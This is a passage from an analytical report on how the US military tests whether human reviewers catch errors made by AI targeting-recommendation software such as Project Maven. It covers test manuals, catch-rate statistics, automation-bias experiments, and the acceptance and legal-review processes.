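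Testers can then examine the model by itself, for instance by measuring its errors or trying to fool it. After that, they test it inside the complete system. The manual's wording gives the operator some priority, because tests of the model alone "may include" the listed steps, while tests of the integrated system "must include" an evaluation of how the model interacts with the human-machine team.

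However, only the model has to reach a required score. The manual provides for repeated training "until the trained model reaches the required performance metrics", which come from the requirements process. It has no matching instruction to retrain reviewers, redesign the screen or add staff until the people and software together reach a required score. Similarly, each programme's test strategy must include the model's accuracy, precision and recall, but for the people it must include only a "human-machine teaming evaluation strategy", with no specified metrics.

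Testers could also use the withheld data to test reviewers. They could run the software on the independent set, collect the nominations it gets wrong, and mix them into a reviewer's queue. The reviewer would then face mistakes the software actually makes, which may be harder to spot than mistakes a trainer invents. The manual doesn't propose this. Testers would have to keep the images out of the reviewers' training as well, or the reviewers might remember the answers.

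### The eight human-machine measures

Paragraph 3.3 of the Department of Defense manual lists what operational testers must evaluate about "human-machine integration". The right-hand column below shows how each item applies to targeting software.

| Item | What testers evaluate | What it could show about a reviewer of nominations |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Tasks | What the system, "including the human", should do, how, and what might prevent it | Whether anyone has defined the check that the reviewer should make |
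| (b) Usability | The user's experience, the interface and ease of use | Whether rejecting is as easy as approving, if testers think to compare them |
| (c) Accuracy, response time and workload | How often the system performs its tasks correctly or does something unintended, how fast it responds, and how much work it can handle | Little, unless "the system" includes the reviewer |
| (d) Prediction | How well the user can predict and interpret the system's actions, including outside its normal limits | Whether the reviewer knows when the software confuses one vehicle with another |
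| (e) Confidence | Whether confidence exists between user and system, and whether the user can interpret its decisions | Whether the reviewer trusts the software, deservedly or not |
| (f) Unexpected behaviour | Whether the user can recognise it and react in time to prevent a bad outcome | Whether the reviewer catches wrong nominations, if testers count those as unexpected behaviour |
| (g) Support | The instructions and resources that users receive | Whether the training material covers the software's typical errors |
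| (h) Teaming | The "operational effectiveness and suitability of human-machine teaming" | Possibly the error rate after review, since the item has no further definition |

The meaning of item (c) depends on whether "the system" includes the reviewer. If it does, as in item (a), accuracy means the accuracy of decisions after review, which is the figure a commander needs. But item (c) also covers how quickly the system responds to its user, which makes sense only if the user is outside the system. On that reading, "workload" means how many images the software can process, and software could get an excellent workload result in a test even if it produces nominations far faster than anyone can check them.

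Item (e) has a different problem, which is that confidence in the software is useful only if the software is reliable. An officer who approves everything in two seconds may be very confident. Item (f) is the most promising because it concerns what people do, but a wrong nomination may look normal on the screen.

None of the eight items has a threshold. The manual also requires testers to define when they have tested enough, but both of its examples concern the test data, such as how much it differs from the training data, rather than how many reviewers take part, how tired they are or how many wrong nominations they see. As with the human-judgement clause, a single number would not suit every system, but the manual could have required each programme to set its own.

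Similarly, every item listed in the manual's paragraph on contracts concerns the product, though the list isn't exhaustive. Testers are to help the programme manager obtain access to the developer's computing environment, training data, models and methods. They should also get safety documents, software emulations and descriptions of the interfaces between components.

The Department of Defense guidebook recommends "instrumentation of the human" where people work closely with the AI, meaning equipment or software that records what users do and how they cope. It warns that the contract would have to specify this. For targeting software, this might be a record of which evidence windows a reviewer opened. The guidebook adds that the contract might require the government to provide typical users for the tests, because a supplier can't assign staff officers to them itself.

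### Workload, calibrated trust and teaming

The *Policies and Guides Change Log* from DAU, the Pentagon's university for acquisition staff, gives the guidebook's date as 27 February 2025. The guidebook's advice is not binding. Its chapter on requirements still describes JCIDS, a process the Pentagon has since replaced, but its advice on testing people doesn't depend on that process.

Much of that advice comes from a 2024 framework by the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office for testing human-systems integration. According to the Department of Defense's summary, it covers 13 concepts, including what users believe about how the system works, whether they know its limits, how much they rely on it and how good their training is.

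Testers should measure users' workload in normal and abnormal conditions, and check whether users still understand the information when work suddenly piles up. The guidebook adds that someone who monitors an AI has to remain effective when overloaded, tired or bored. In the invented headquarters with ten reviewers, a proper test would therefore include the two hours in which 200 nominations arrive and a dull night shift in which 40 sound nominations precede one bad one.

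The framework also sensibly calls for testers to assess training on representative users, "not engineers, contractors, or 'golden' crews". A supplier's best demonstrator may catch every error, but testers would learn very little from that about how a reservist in the second week on the job would perform.

Trust is "calibrated" when people rely on a system as much as its performance deserves. The guidebook warns about people trusting a machine too much, which is automation bias, or too little, and suggests addressing both through training and the choice of users. Testers should compare trust with performance under different conditions because an overall average can mislead. Suppose 90% of nominations are right. A reviewer who rejects one in ten at random approves 90% of them, which matches the software's accuracy, but catches only 10% of its errors. The share of wrong targets among those approved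 stays at 10%, the same as without a review.

Teaming is the least developed of the three. The Department of Defense suggests measuring how far the human and the machine share an understanding of the situation, how they pass tasks to each other, and whether they have enough resources, including attention. But it acknowledges that metrics for human-machine teams "are still evolving" and that testers' ability to judge the quality of a team "remains incomplete". The 2024 framework also calls for new survey scales in several areas and has no ready-made measure of how well a system's explanations work.

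The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*, published in September 2025, also acknowledges as one of its main difficulties that models and measures for teams of people and autonomous systems "are not yet comprehensive or mature". It excludes "human decision aids that do not physically act", so it does not cover software that only recommends targets. Testers of such software can still use its section on measuring team performance, but they are not required to.

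The Pentagon's office for developmental testing takes the same view of AI testing in general. Its web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* describes the necessary methods and tools as "still emerging". Outside the Pentagon, Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) argue in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* that testers have concentrated on the technical product and neglected how it fits together with its operators, though that fit may affect performance. Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI*, want users to take part in testing throughout a system's life, and think that traditional methods for studying users need adapting to AI that changes after delivery.

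These gaps affect some measurements more than others. Perhaps nobody yet knows how to score the "cohesion" of a reviewer and a computer-vision model, but counting the wrong nominations the reviewer approves is much simpler, provided testers know which ones are wrong. The guidebook itself describes the practicality of human control under realistic conditions as "readily addressed by a properly designed test regime".

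The count would not show why reviewers made their decisions. The guidebook points out that good outcomes can come from bad decisions, and that testers need to know the reasons before they can expect the same result elsewhere. A reviewer might reject a wrong nomination because the evidence contradicted it, or because the picture was blurred and the shift was ending. Only the first reason is likely to lead to another correct rejection when the picture is clear but shows the wrong vehicle. Even so, testers who have the count know more than testers who are waiting for a mature theory of teamwork.

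### Why model accuracy cannot stand in for oversight

The Department of Defense manual defines accuracy as the percentage of a model's classifications that are correct, so a model can have high accuracy even when many of its nominations are wrong. Suppose a supplier's software examines 100,000 objects, of which 700 are real targets. It nominates 600 objects, of which 540 are real targets and 60 are not, and it misses the other 160 targets. It has made 220 mistakes in 100,000 classifications, so the supplier can report an accuracy of about 99.8%, even though one nomination in ten is wrong.

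Precision, the share of nominations that are right, is more informative and is 90% here. Recall, the share of real targets that the software finds, is 77%. A programme office that rewards a supplier only for recall will tend to get more wrong nominations, because the easiest way to miss fewer targets is to flag more objects. The Department of Defense guidebook gives the example of a chemical-weapons detector that is rewarded so heavily for catching every attack that it raises too many false alarms to be usable. With targeting software, reviewers have to check the false alarms, which leaves them less time for each nomination.

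But even precision describes only what reaches the reviewer. To find out what leaves the reviewer's desk, testers need three numbers:

- *w*, the share of nominations that are wrong
- *c*, the share of wrong nominations that the reviewer rejects
- *r*, the share of right nominations that the reviewer also rejects, by mistake

The joint error of software and reviewer is then:

wrong share of approved targets = *w*(1 − *c*) ÷ [*w*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *w*)(1 − *r*)]

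The formula divides the number of wrong nominations that pass review by the total number that pass. The table applies it to 600 nominations a day, assuming the reviewer mistakenly rejects 5% of the correct ones.

| Wrong nominations from the software | Wrong ones that the reviewer rejects | Wrong targets approved per day | Wrong share of approved targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 12 | 2.3% |
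| 10% | 20% | 48 | 8.6% |
| 5% | 20% | 24 | 4.2% |

The first two rows have the same software and accuracy figure, but the weaker reviewer approves 36 more wrong targets a day. For the weaker reviewer to match the 2.3% in the first row, the supplier would have to cut the software's wrong nominations from 10% to 2.7%.

In the last row, the supplier has halved the software's errors, which a test of the model alone would record as a clear success. But if reviewers respond by checking less, and their catch rate falls from 80% to 20%, they approve twice as many wrong targets as before. These numbers are invented, and a better model doesn't necessarily make reviewers careless. But the programme office can't find out whether it has by testing only the model.

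The formula uses a single catch rate, *c*, but a reviewer may catch every water tanker the software mislabels as a rocket launcher and miss every mislabelled school bus. Testers should therefore report the catch rate for each important kind of error as well as the average. The guidebook gives similar advice about the software, whose typical performance can look good even when its worst mistakes are severe and hard to predict.

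### What it costs to prove that reviewers catch errors

To measure a catch rate, testers plant nominations they know to be wrong and count how many the reviewer rejects. Testers can learn little from a few planted errors. Under the invented competence requirement in the earlier table, each reviewer had to catch 18 of 20 wrong nominations, or 90%. A reviewer who really catches only 80% would still pass about one time in five by luck. From a score of 18 out of 20, testers can be 95% confident only that the reviewer's true catch rate is above about 72%.

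Suppose the buyer wants 95% confidence that a reviewer misses fewer than 5% of wrong nominations. A reviewer who misses exactly 5% has a 0.95 chance of catching each one, and a 0.95 × 0.95 chance of catching two in a row. The chance of catching all of them falls below 5% only at the 59th:

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

So the reviewer must catch all 59 planted errors. "95% confidence" here means that a reviewer who misses 5% or more of errors would pass such a test at most one time in twenty.

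Reviewers must also check correct nominations, because they would soon notice if every nomination were wrong. If one in ten is wrong and each nomination takes ten minutes to check, each reviewer must do the following amounts of work.

| Claim to support with 95% confidence | Planted errors, all caught | Nominations in the test | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses fewer than 20% | 14 | 140 | 23 |
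| Misses fewer than 10% | 29 | 290 | 48 |
| Misses fewer than 5% | 59 | 590 | 98 |
| Misses fewer than 1% | 299 | 2,990 | 498 |

At the 5% level, testing all ten reviewers in the invented headquarters would take nearly 1,000 hours. Requiring a perfect score is also harsh on good reviewers, since one who misses just 1% of errors would still fail the 59-error test about 45% of the time. Testers can allow one miss, but then they need 93 planted errors for the same level of proof. A programme could save time by making half of the nominations wrong, but this might make reviewers much more suspicious than in an ordinary week.

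The arithmetic also assumes that the trials are independent and that every planted error has the same chance of getting past the reviewer. Real tests can easily break these assumptions. If all 59 errors are water tankers, a reviewer who recognises the first will look for the others, and the test amounts to far fewer than 59 separate trials. Fatigue can make later errors more likely to get through, since a reviewer may catch everything in the morning and very little after eight hours. People who know they are being tested may also be more careful than they are at work.

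Pooling the results takes less testing but proves less. If ten reviewers each catch all six planted errors, the headquarters has a perfect score of 60 out of 60. That score is evidence about the group's average, not about each member. Suppose nine of the reviewers never miss an error and the tenth misses one in five. The group would still get a perfect score 26% of the time, and the tenth reviewer would then review real targets alone.

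A programme office could reasonably decide that 98 hours per reviewer is too much. It might accept the 20% level for each person and the 5% level for the group, or plant errors in ordinary training over several months. The decision at least requires someone to state how many missed errors the military will accept.

### Measures and thresholds for the five parts

The table compares the operational test manual, the 2024 framework as the guidebook presents it, and the guidebook's own advice against the five things the operator needs.

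| Part | Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Yes. Testers compare its accuracy and uncertainty with users' needs, and check that users find it useful and understandable. | None |
| Time | Only indirectly, through users' workload. No measure covers minutes per nomination. | None |
| Competence | Yes. Testers assess whether users know the system's limits, can predict its behaviour and react to the unexpected. | None |
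| Authority to refuse | None for a reviewer who rejects a nomination. Testers do assess whether people can switch off a misbehaving system. | None |
| Record | None for the reviewer's decision. Testers keep records of data, model versions and unexpected results. | None |

The operator's authority and the record have neither a measure nor a threshold, although testers could easily check both by counting clicks and reading the log. Testers would find it harder to learn from a trial whether a colonel will punish a reviewer for rejecting too much, because people behave better when outsiders are watching.

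The missing thresholds may exist in individual programmes' requirements, which the public can't see. The Department of Defense guidebook acknowledges the need for them. It says that the human-judgement clause, where it applies, "will need to be specified as a testable hypothesis", and that the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI lack well-established metrics.

The joint-error formula offers one way to write such a hypothesis: "At 600 nominations a day, no more than 3% of the targets that reviewers approve shall be wrong." If 10% of nominations are wrong and reviewers reject 5% of the correct ones, they must catch about 74% of the errors to meet this threshold. If the software gets worse and 20% of nominations are wrong, reviewers must catch about 88%. The buyer can meet the threshold by improving the software, the review or both.

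A joint threshold is not enough by itself. If only 3% of the software's nominations are wrong, reviewers can meet the threshold by approving everything, and so pass the test without any oversight. When the enemy changes its camouflage and the software makes many more errors, nobody will have tested whether the reviewers can catch them. The requirement therefore also needs a minimum catch rate for reviewers.

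The requirement should state a maximum error rate for the reviewers and software as a number, rather than require them to make no more errors than the current staff do. It should also state the workload at which testers will measure that rate and the kinds of error they will count. The guidebook warns that comparisons with people are ambiguous, because the buyer has to choose between the best person and the average one, and between peak and typical performance. People's results also vary a great deal. The current staff's error rate can still show whether a limit of 3% is ambitious or lax.

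## What experiments show about people checking machine recommendations

A requirement to check every nomination works only if the people checking catch errors. Automation bias undermines the check by letting wrong targets through. The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, in which people turn down a machine's advice even when it is good, so they reject sound nominations or ignore a correct warning. In the joint-error formula, automation bias lowers the catch rate *c*, and algorithm aversion raises *r*, the rate of mistaken rejections.

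### Friendly or hostile aircraft

Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official behind the 2023 directive, has also studied this problem experimentally. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants completed ten rounds in which the aircraft's features were partly or wholly hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most rounds, they then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied the source of the advice, whether that source had finished testing and training, and whether the advice was right.

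People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. With other factors held constant, the chance of switching to follow the AI was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for people in the middle and 16% for people with the most. Describing the AI as thoroughly tested raised switching by just under two percentage points.

People with a little knowledge of AI deferred most, which is a concern because the Army guide asks Maven's users for a "cursory understanding" of the software. But the differences are modest, and switching isn't necessarily a mistake. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. Among people who did badly in practice, switches that changed the result were corrections about half the time for those with little AI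 background and nearly 70% of the time for those with the most.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The researchers counted errors only in the easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough to check the advice.

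The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of those rounds, and the civilians in 9.0%. These figures include rounds in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians after statistical adjustment. A cadet who had already made the same mistake as the AI had no need to switch and wasn't counted as following it, so the 8.3% doesn't mean that cadets caught about 92% of the AI's errors.

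Kahn and her co-authors also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds, about as often as civilians did (45.1%). The figure for cadets may be much too high. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and about 44% of all rounds had AI advice, so cadets would have received advice in roughly 519 easier rounds. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer may have been counted as rejecting good advice.

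The cadets' lower error rate is more convincing, but it doesn't show that West Point's teaching was the cause, because people weren't randomly assigned to West Point. The cadets scored 77% in practice and the civilians 52%. The gap in errors remained after adjusting for practice scores, but the groups differed in other ways. The civilians had also taken the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

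The cadets responded to information about reliability, switching in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it wasn't. The "well-tested" adviser was right no more often than the other. A false assurance about testing can therefore change what trained people do.

### From a talking robot to a replica of a targeting system

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports much more deference. In the first experiment, 135 people played a drone-warfare simulation. They saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants could then change their answer and had to decide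 whether to fire a missile.

When a robot disagreed with them, participants reversed 58.3% of their identifications. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%, close to chance. It made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen.

The task wasn't meant to resemble real target identification. When the image reappeared, it contained no evidence about who was there, so participants could only choose between their uncertain memory and advice that came with a warning that it might be wrong. Those who kept their first answer had rated their confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who changed it.

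An Australian experiment found almost no deference to machine labels. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, asked 81 officer cadets to act as a gunner watching through a remote camera to protect colleagues. In each of 12 clips of about 20 seconds, someone appeared and produced either a weapon or a harmless object, and the cadet decided whether to shoot. A label on the screen was right, wrong or absent. The first 54 cadets saw clear footage. When the labels made no difference, the researchers darkened and blurred the clips for another 27.

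The labels still had no statistically significant effect. In one blurred series, cadets made the right decision 72.2% of the time with wrong labels, 69.4% with right ones and 66.7% with none. With so few cadets, those differences are probably due to chance, but a moderate effect could have gone undetected. The object the person held mattered far more. In one clear series, the estimated chance of a right decision about a wrongly labelled person in military clothing was 94% when the person held a rifle and 32% when the person held an oddly shaped camera.

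So the labels neither misled the cadets when wrong nor measurably helped them when right. Many cadets said they stopped trusting the software after its first mistake, which was sensible because half the labels in the full set of clips were wrong. With software that is right nine times in ten, the same reaction would lead people to disregard mostly correct labels.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, comes closest to a real targeting cell. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part in two experiments with a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence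 officers than from the AI, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. This difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

This is good evidence against the common assumption that soldiers defer to a machine more than to a colleague, but weaker evidence that they catch errors. Suppose a unit approves 80% of wrong targets when an officer recommends them and 70% when software does. The unit trusts the software less than the officer, but it still approves most of the software's wrong targets. Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

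The four experiments differ too much for a strict comparison, but people deferred to the machine most when they had nothing to check its advice against. When they could see the aircraft's features, they followed wrong advice much less, and the Australian cadets, who could see the whole scene, barely reacted to the labels. A reviewer who sees only a yellow box and a blurred shape is in a situation closer to that of the participants in the robot experiment.

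### Time, order and the screen

The effect of extra time is less clear than a ten-minute rule implies. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 people made estimates from pathology images with AI advice. Time pressure raised their reliance on the advice from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it fully, so it influenced them more whether it was good or bad. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine, describes earlier work with the opposite result, in which people with more time were more likely to drop their first answer and accept the AI's.

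*Raising the Stakes* (2025) found that people who deliberated longer were better at resisting wrong advice but made less use of right advice. If reviewers behave the same way, a longer check will catch more wrong targets but also reject more sound ones. Causation may also run the other way, because people take longer over cases they already doubt.

People who give their own judgement first have something to compare with the machine's answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 participants answered before they saw an AI's prediction. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 81.8% of the time if they had been least confident in their own, and 35.9% of the time if they had been most confident. But confidence helps a reviewer only when it is justified, and the Australian cadets were very confident even when they were wrong.

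Unlike that study, an experiment described in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* compared the two orders. It found that under time pressure people answered faster when the advice came first, with similar accuracy. For a fleeting target, advice first may be the better choice. In deliberate targeting, there is usually time for the reviewer to answer first, which would also let the log record which answers changed after the software's label appeared. The buyer would have to ask for this, since a display like Maven's labels the object from the start.

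Showing people the AI's confidence has had more encouraging results. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), this helped people follow the AI when it was right and resist it when it was wrong. *First Impressions* (2026) cites similar work on house prices, in which a confidence score brought people's trust closer to the model's actual reliability. But a score can only help if it is low when the software is wrong. If the software labels a water tanker a rocket launcher with 97% confidence, the score will make the mistake more persuasive.

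Written explanations help people detect errors much less than their popularity suggests. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested increasingly rich displays of advice that was right 75% of the time. With richer displays, people agreed with the advice more often but got no better at telling right advice from wrong. From the plainest display to the richest, acceptance of right advice rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, while rejection of wrong advice fell from 43.8% to 35.4%.

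If reviewers in the invented headquarters behaved this way with 600 nominations a day, 60 of them wrong, they would approve about 34 wrong targets with the plain display and 39 with the rich one. With the rich display they would also approve about 52 more correct targets, so the wrong share of approved targets would hardly change, from 8.4% to 8.5%. A commander who wanted more correct targets might call this a success, even though reviewers would approve about five more wrong targets a day.

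Explanations from language models can increase people's reliance on wrong recommendations. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely on the AI more, mostly when its prediction was wrong, and their accuracy did not meaningfully change. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large experiment in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Links to sources reduced overreliance, as did visible inconsistencies in the wrong explanations.

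In the Israeli study, more detail made people as willing to act on the AI's information as on an officer's. According to the abstract, explanation also led to "more thoughtful evaluations". That would be an improvement if it helped people separate good recommendations from bad ones, but a higher approval rate alone can't show that it did. Source data, which a reviewer can check, also differs from a fluent paragraph about why the software is right.

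Questions that prompt people to reflect have had mixed results. *First Impressions* cites a study of diabetes prediction in which guided reflection alongside explanations reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. In *Engaging with AI*, people who answered reflective questions still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong.

### Training, fatigue and accountability

The West Point results are compatible with the idea that training helps, but a lecture on the dangers of automation may not be enough. People also learn from the software they use. Kahn and her co-authors cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with software that is constantly accurate than with software whose accuracy varies. So the better the software gets, the fewer mistakes reviewers see, and the less reason they have to look for more. Planting known errors in routine work would give reviewers some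 practice at catching them.

When most alerts are false, people respond less to all of them, including the real ones. Lowering the software's confidence cut-off may therefore make reviewers less responsive to good nominations, as well as giving them more to review.

*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 36 active-duty personnel formally trained to search sonar images for threats on the seabed. The participants stayed awake for more than 24 hours and did four search sessions. They did the first unaided while alert, and the other three with software that highlighted possible targets but sometimes missed real ones or flagged harmless objects.

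The operators' accuracy held up as they grew tired, which gives some support for machine help. The software may not be the reason, though, because its cues hadn't improved detection when the operators were alert, and nobody did an unaided session while tired. Fatigue did make the operators' confidence a poorer guide to whether they were right, and their trust in the software fell although it behaved the same way throughout. A tired reviewer's "high confidence" in a log is therefore weak evidence that the check was sound. The study doesn't show what happens when a reviewer has 60 nominations an hour instead of six.

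There is less direct evidence on accountability. *Raising the Stakes* found a tendency, though not a firm result, for people to defer more to wrong AI advice when the stakes were higher. This is a reason not to assume that fear of a bad outcome makes people check harder, although high stakes differ from having to explain a decision to an inspector. Someone worried about blame may find it safer to agree with the software.

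Reviewers who can't tell whether a recommendation is right also need to be able to say so. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people given AI advice were less willing to admit they didn't know, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. Reviewers may rarely use a "defer" button unless commanders treat deferring as a normal part of the job.

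### Patriot and Aegis

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis are highly automated air-defence systems that can track, classify and engage aircraft and missiles. In 2003, during the Iraq war, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to faults in automated tracking and identification, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, and a British inquiry found that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.

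*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares this with the Navy's handling of Aegis. It concludes that doctrine, training and certification can lead organisations to use the same technologies differently, and that choices in each can build in automation bias. On Aegis ships, commanders set in advance what the system may do by itself against particular kinds of threat, so automatic engagement is a decision someone has made for the situation rather than the default.

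The Navy had a disaster of the opposite kind in 1988, one in which paying more attention to the machine would have helped. The Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and her co-authors write that Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this. The Navy's own inquiry supports a narrower version, in which the ship's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported it descending.

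The three shootdowns show that a human check can fail in both directions, and that an armed force can train people out of checking. They don't show which service had the lower error rate, because ships and land batteries face different threats and there is no public count of the times crews correctly overruled either system. A well-designed reject button will make little difference if a unit rewards speed and treats acceptance as the default.

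### What to require, and whom to test

The experiments justify some requirements much better than others.

| Possible requirement | Support from the evidence |
|---|---|
| The screen shows the source data behind a nomination and any conflicting record. | Fairly good. People resist wrong advice better when they can check it, and links to sources reduce overreliance. |
| A supplier may add written explanations only if reviewers catch at least as many wrong nominations with them as without. | Good. Several experiments found that explanations raised acceptance of wrong advice. |
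| The screen shows a confidence score that testers have compared with the software's actual errors. | Moderate, from civilian tasks. |
| In deliberate targeting, reviewers record their own identification before they see the software's. | Moderate. The direct comparison of the two orders measured speed and accuracy under time pressure, when going first has less to offer. |
| Supervisors plant wrong nominations in routine work and tell reviewers afterwards which they missed. | Indirect. It follows from what people do with highly accurate software. |
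| Each nomination gets a minimum review time. | Weak by itself. It makes a proper check possible, but longer deliberation also goes with rejecting good advice. |

A headquarters would still need to test these with its own staff, because most experiments use people unlike them. Online participants seem to make more mistakes than practitioners. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, people recruited through Prolific made mistakes in 75.5% of cases where the AI's label was wrong, compared with 66.0% for tutors. When participants saw the AI's written reasoning without highlighting, the two groups no longer differed significantly, so expertise may protect people less against persuasive text than against a bare label. The gap between West Point cadets and civilians was wider. Studies of the general public may therefore overstate how often a trained reviewer would follow bad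 advice.

These experiments may also miss the carelessness that comes with routine. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, in which few people would become complacent, and its advice was wrong about half the time. A targeting cell might spend months using software that is right 90% or 95% of the time, with a commander waiting for the list. The Israeli personnel and the sonar operators are closer to the people who would do this work, but the first study compared sources of advice and the second tested fatigue over a day or so. A programme office can use this research to choose which screens and routines to try. To measure a catch rate that it can write into a requirement, it will have to plant errors among the nominations its own reviewers handle, at the end of a shift as well as the beginning.

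## Who accepts the system, and on what evidence

A programme office might plant those errors and find that its reviewers catch only 60% of them. That result protects people only if someone who sees it can hold the software back. In the United States, different people normally make five separate decisions, based on different evidence, before a finished product is used.

| Gate | Who signs | What they examine | Does it ask about the operator? |
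|---|---|---|---|
| Contractual acceptance | The contracting officer, or a representative whom the officer appoints | Whether the delivery meets the contract's standards | Only if the contract does |
| Security authorisation | A senior official who answers for the risk to the network | Hacking, leaks and breakdowns | It asks who may log in, but not how they check a nomination |
| Legal review | Lawyers of the service that is buying | Whether a new weapon can be used lawfully | Possibly, if the software counts as a weapon |
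| Operational test report | The service's test agency and, for selected programmes, the Pentagon's test director | How the system performs with trained users in realistic conditions | Yes, but with no general pass mark |
| Decision to field | The official responsible for the programme | All of the above, plus cost and urgency | Only if that official chooses to |

The operational test is the only acceptance step that must involve people using the software. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) requires test agencies to evaluate the version that forces will receive, with trained operators. The agencies send their report to the head of the service and the programme manager, but it mostly informs someone else's decision. An official who reads that reviewers miss four errors in ten can still release the software if they decide that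 the wartime need is too urgent to wait.

The security gate may help create a record of how officers review nominations. Pentagon security rules generally require systems to log what users do, so that investigators can trace an intruder. Such a log could show that an officer opened a nomination and approved it two seconds later, but it probably wouldn't show what evidence was on the screen.

### What officials accepted from Project Maven

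A contracting officer judges a delivery against a surveillance plan, which lists the performance standards, the acceptable quality level and the method of inspection. The Pentagon inspector general's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) examined this step. It covered four contracts and a cooperative agreement from 2018 to 2020. These went to ECS Federal, MORSE Corporation and Carnegie Mellon University, so the findings don't directly concern the product Palantir now sells.

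An Army contracting officer oversaw the contracts, and a manager at the Army Research Laboratory handled them day to day. The chief of Project Maven served as technical monitor and inspected the algorithms, partly by reading test reports and the results of modelling. The manager and the chief met the contractors every week. The developers produced an improved algorithm every six months.

The inspector general found that officials had monitored the contracts successfully and followed the acquisition rules, but that the Maven team had not documented its approach. The team was using provisional metrics and procedures because existing Pentagon practice did not cover AI that changed so quickly. The inspector general warned of lapses as the project grew and staff changed. By the time the evaluation came out, the team had supplied a description of roles, a standard procedure and an acquisition guide,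 and the inspector general had closed its recommendation on documentation.

The inspector general examined whether officials had managed the contracts properly, not whether analysts caught the software's mistakes, so this is not evidence that Maven went unchecked. If the quality standards covered only how well an algorithm detected trucks, a version could pass every inspection while analysts overlooked half its errors. The technical monitor also ran the project. A project chief knows the software's faults better than most people, but also has reasons to want the next version in the field.

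In its reply, the Pentagon's acquisition office suggested agreeing on the detailed criteria at the start of each development cycle, which for Maven lasted 90 days. This schedule would suit a catch rate well, since each cycle could end with a short trial of reviewers. But it would also let a team that was running late agree on an easier standard for the next cycle.

### Whether lawyers must review targeting software

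Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, requires its parties to determine whether using any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law in some or all circumstances. Britain, Australia and Poland are parties. The United States and Israel are not, but American policy still requires a legal review of new weapons.

The treaty doesn't settle whether software that only recommends targets needs legal review. A government can argue that such software resembles a map or a database, because it harms nobody until a person decides to use a weapon, and that reviewing everything that informs a strike would mean reviewing weather forecasts. The opposing argument relies on the words "means or method". A force that strikes whoever a model recommends has arguably adopted a new method of warfare, even if its weapons are old. This second reading seems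 better for software that recommends people or buildings as targets, because changing the model can change who dies. The American duty is narrower because it concerns weapons and weapon systems.

*Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026) reported on 30 November 2026 that Poland had signed its own contract for Maven, so Poland now has to form a view of the system. NATO also has a version, but the alliance is not a party to the treaty. Any duty to review that version therefore falls on the member states that are parties, and each may assume that another has done the review.

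A legal review could help the operator if the lawyers attached conditions. They might find the software lawful for deliberate targeting as long as a trained person verifies each nomination against its sources. That condition would then belong in the concept of employment. To judge whether it was realistic, the lawyers would need to know how often the people verifying nominations catch errors, but the test that measures this often comes after the review. They would also need to hear about updates, because their approval means little if a later version nominates different people.

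### When use comes before the full test

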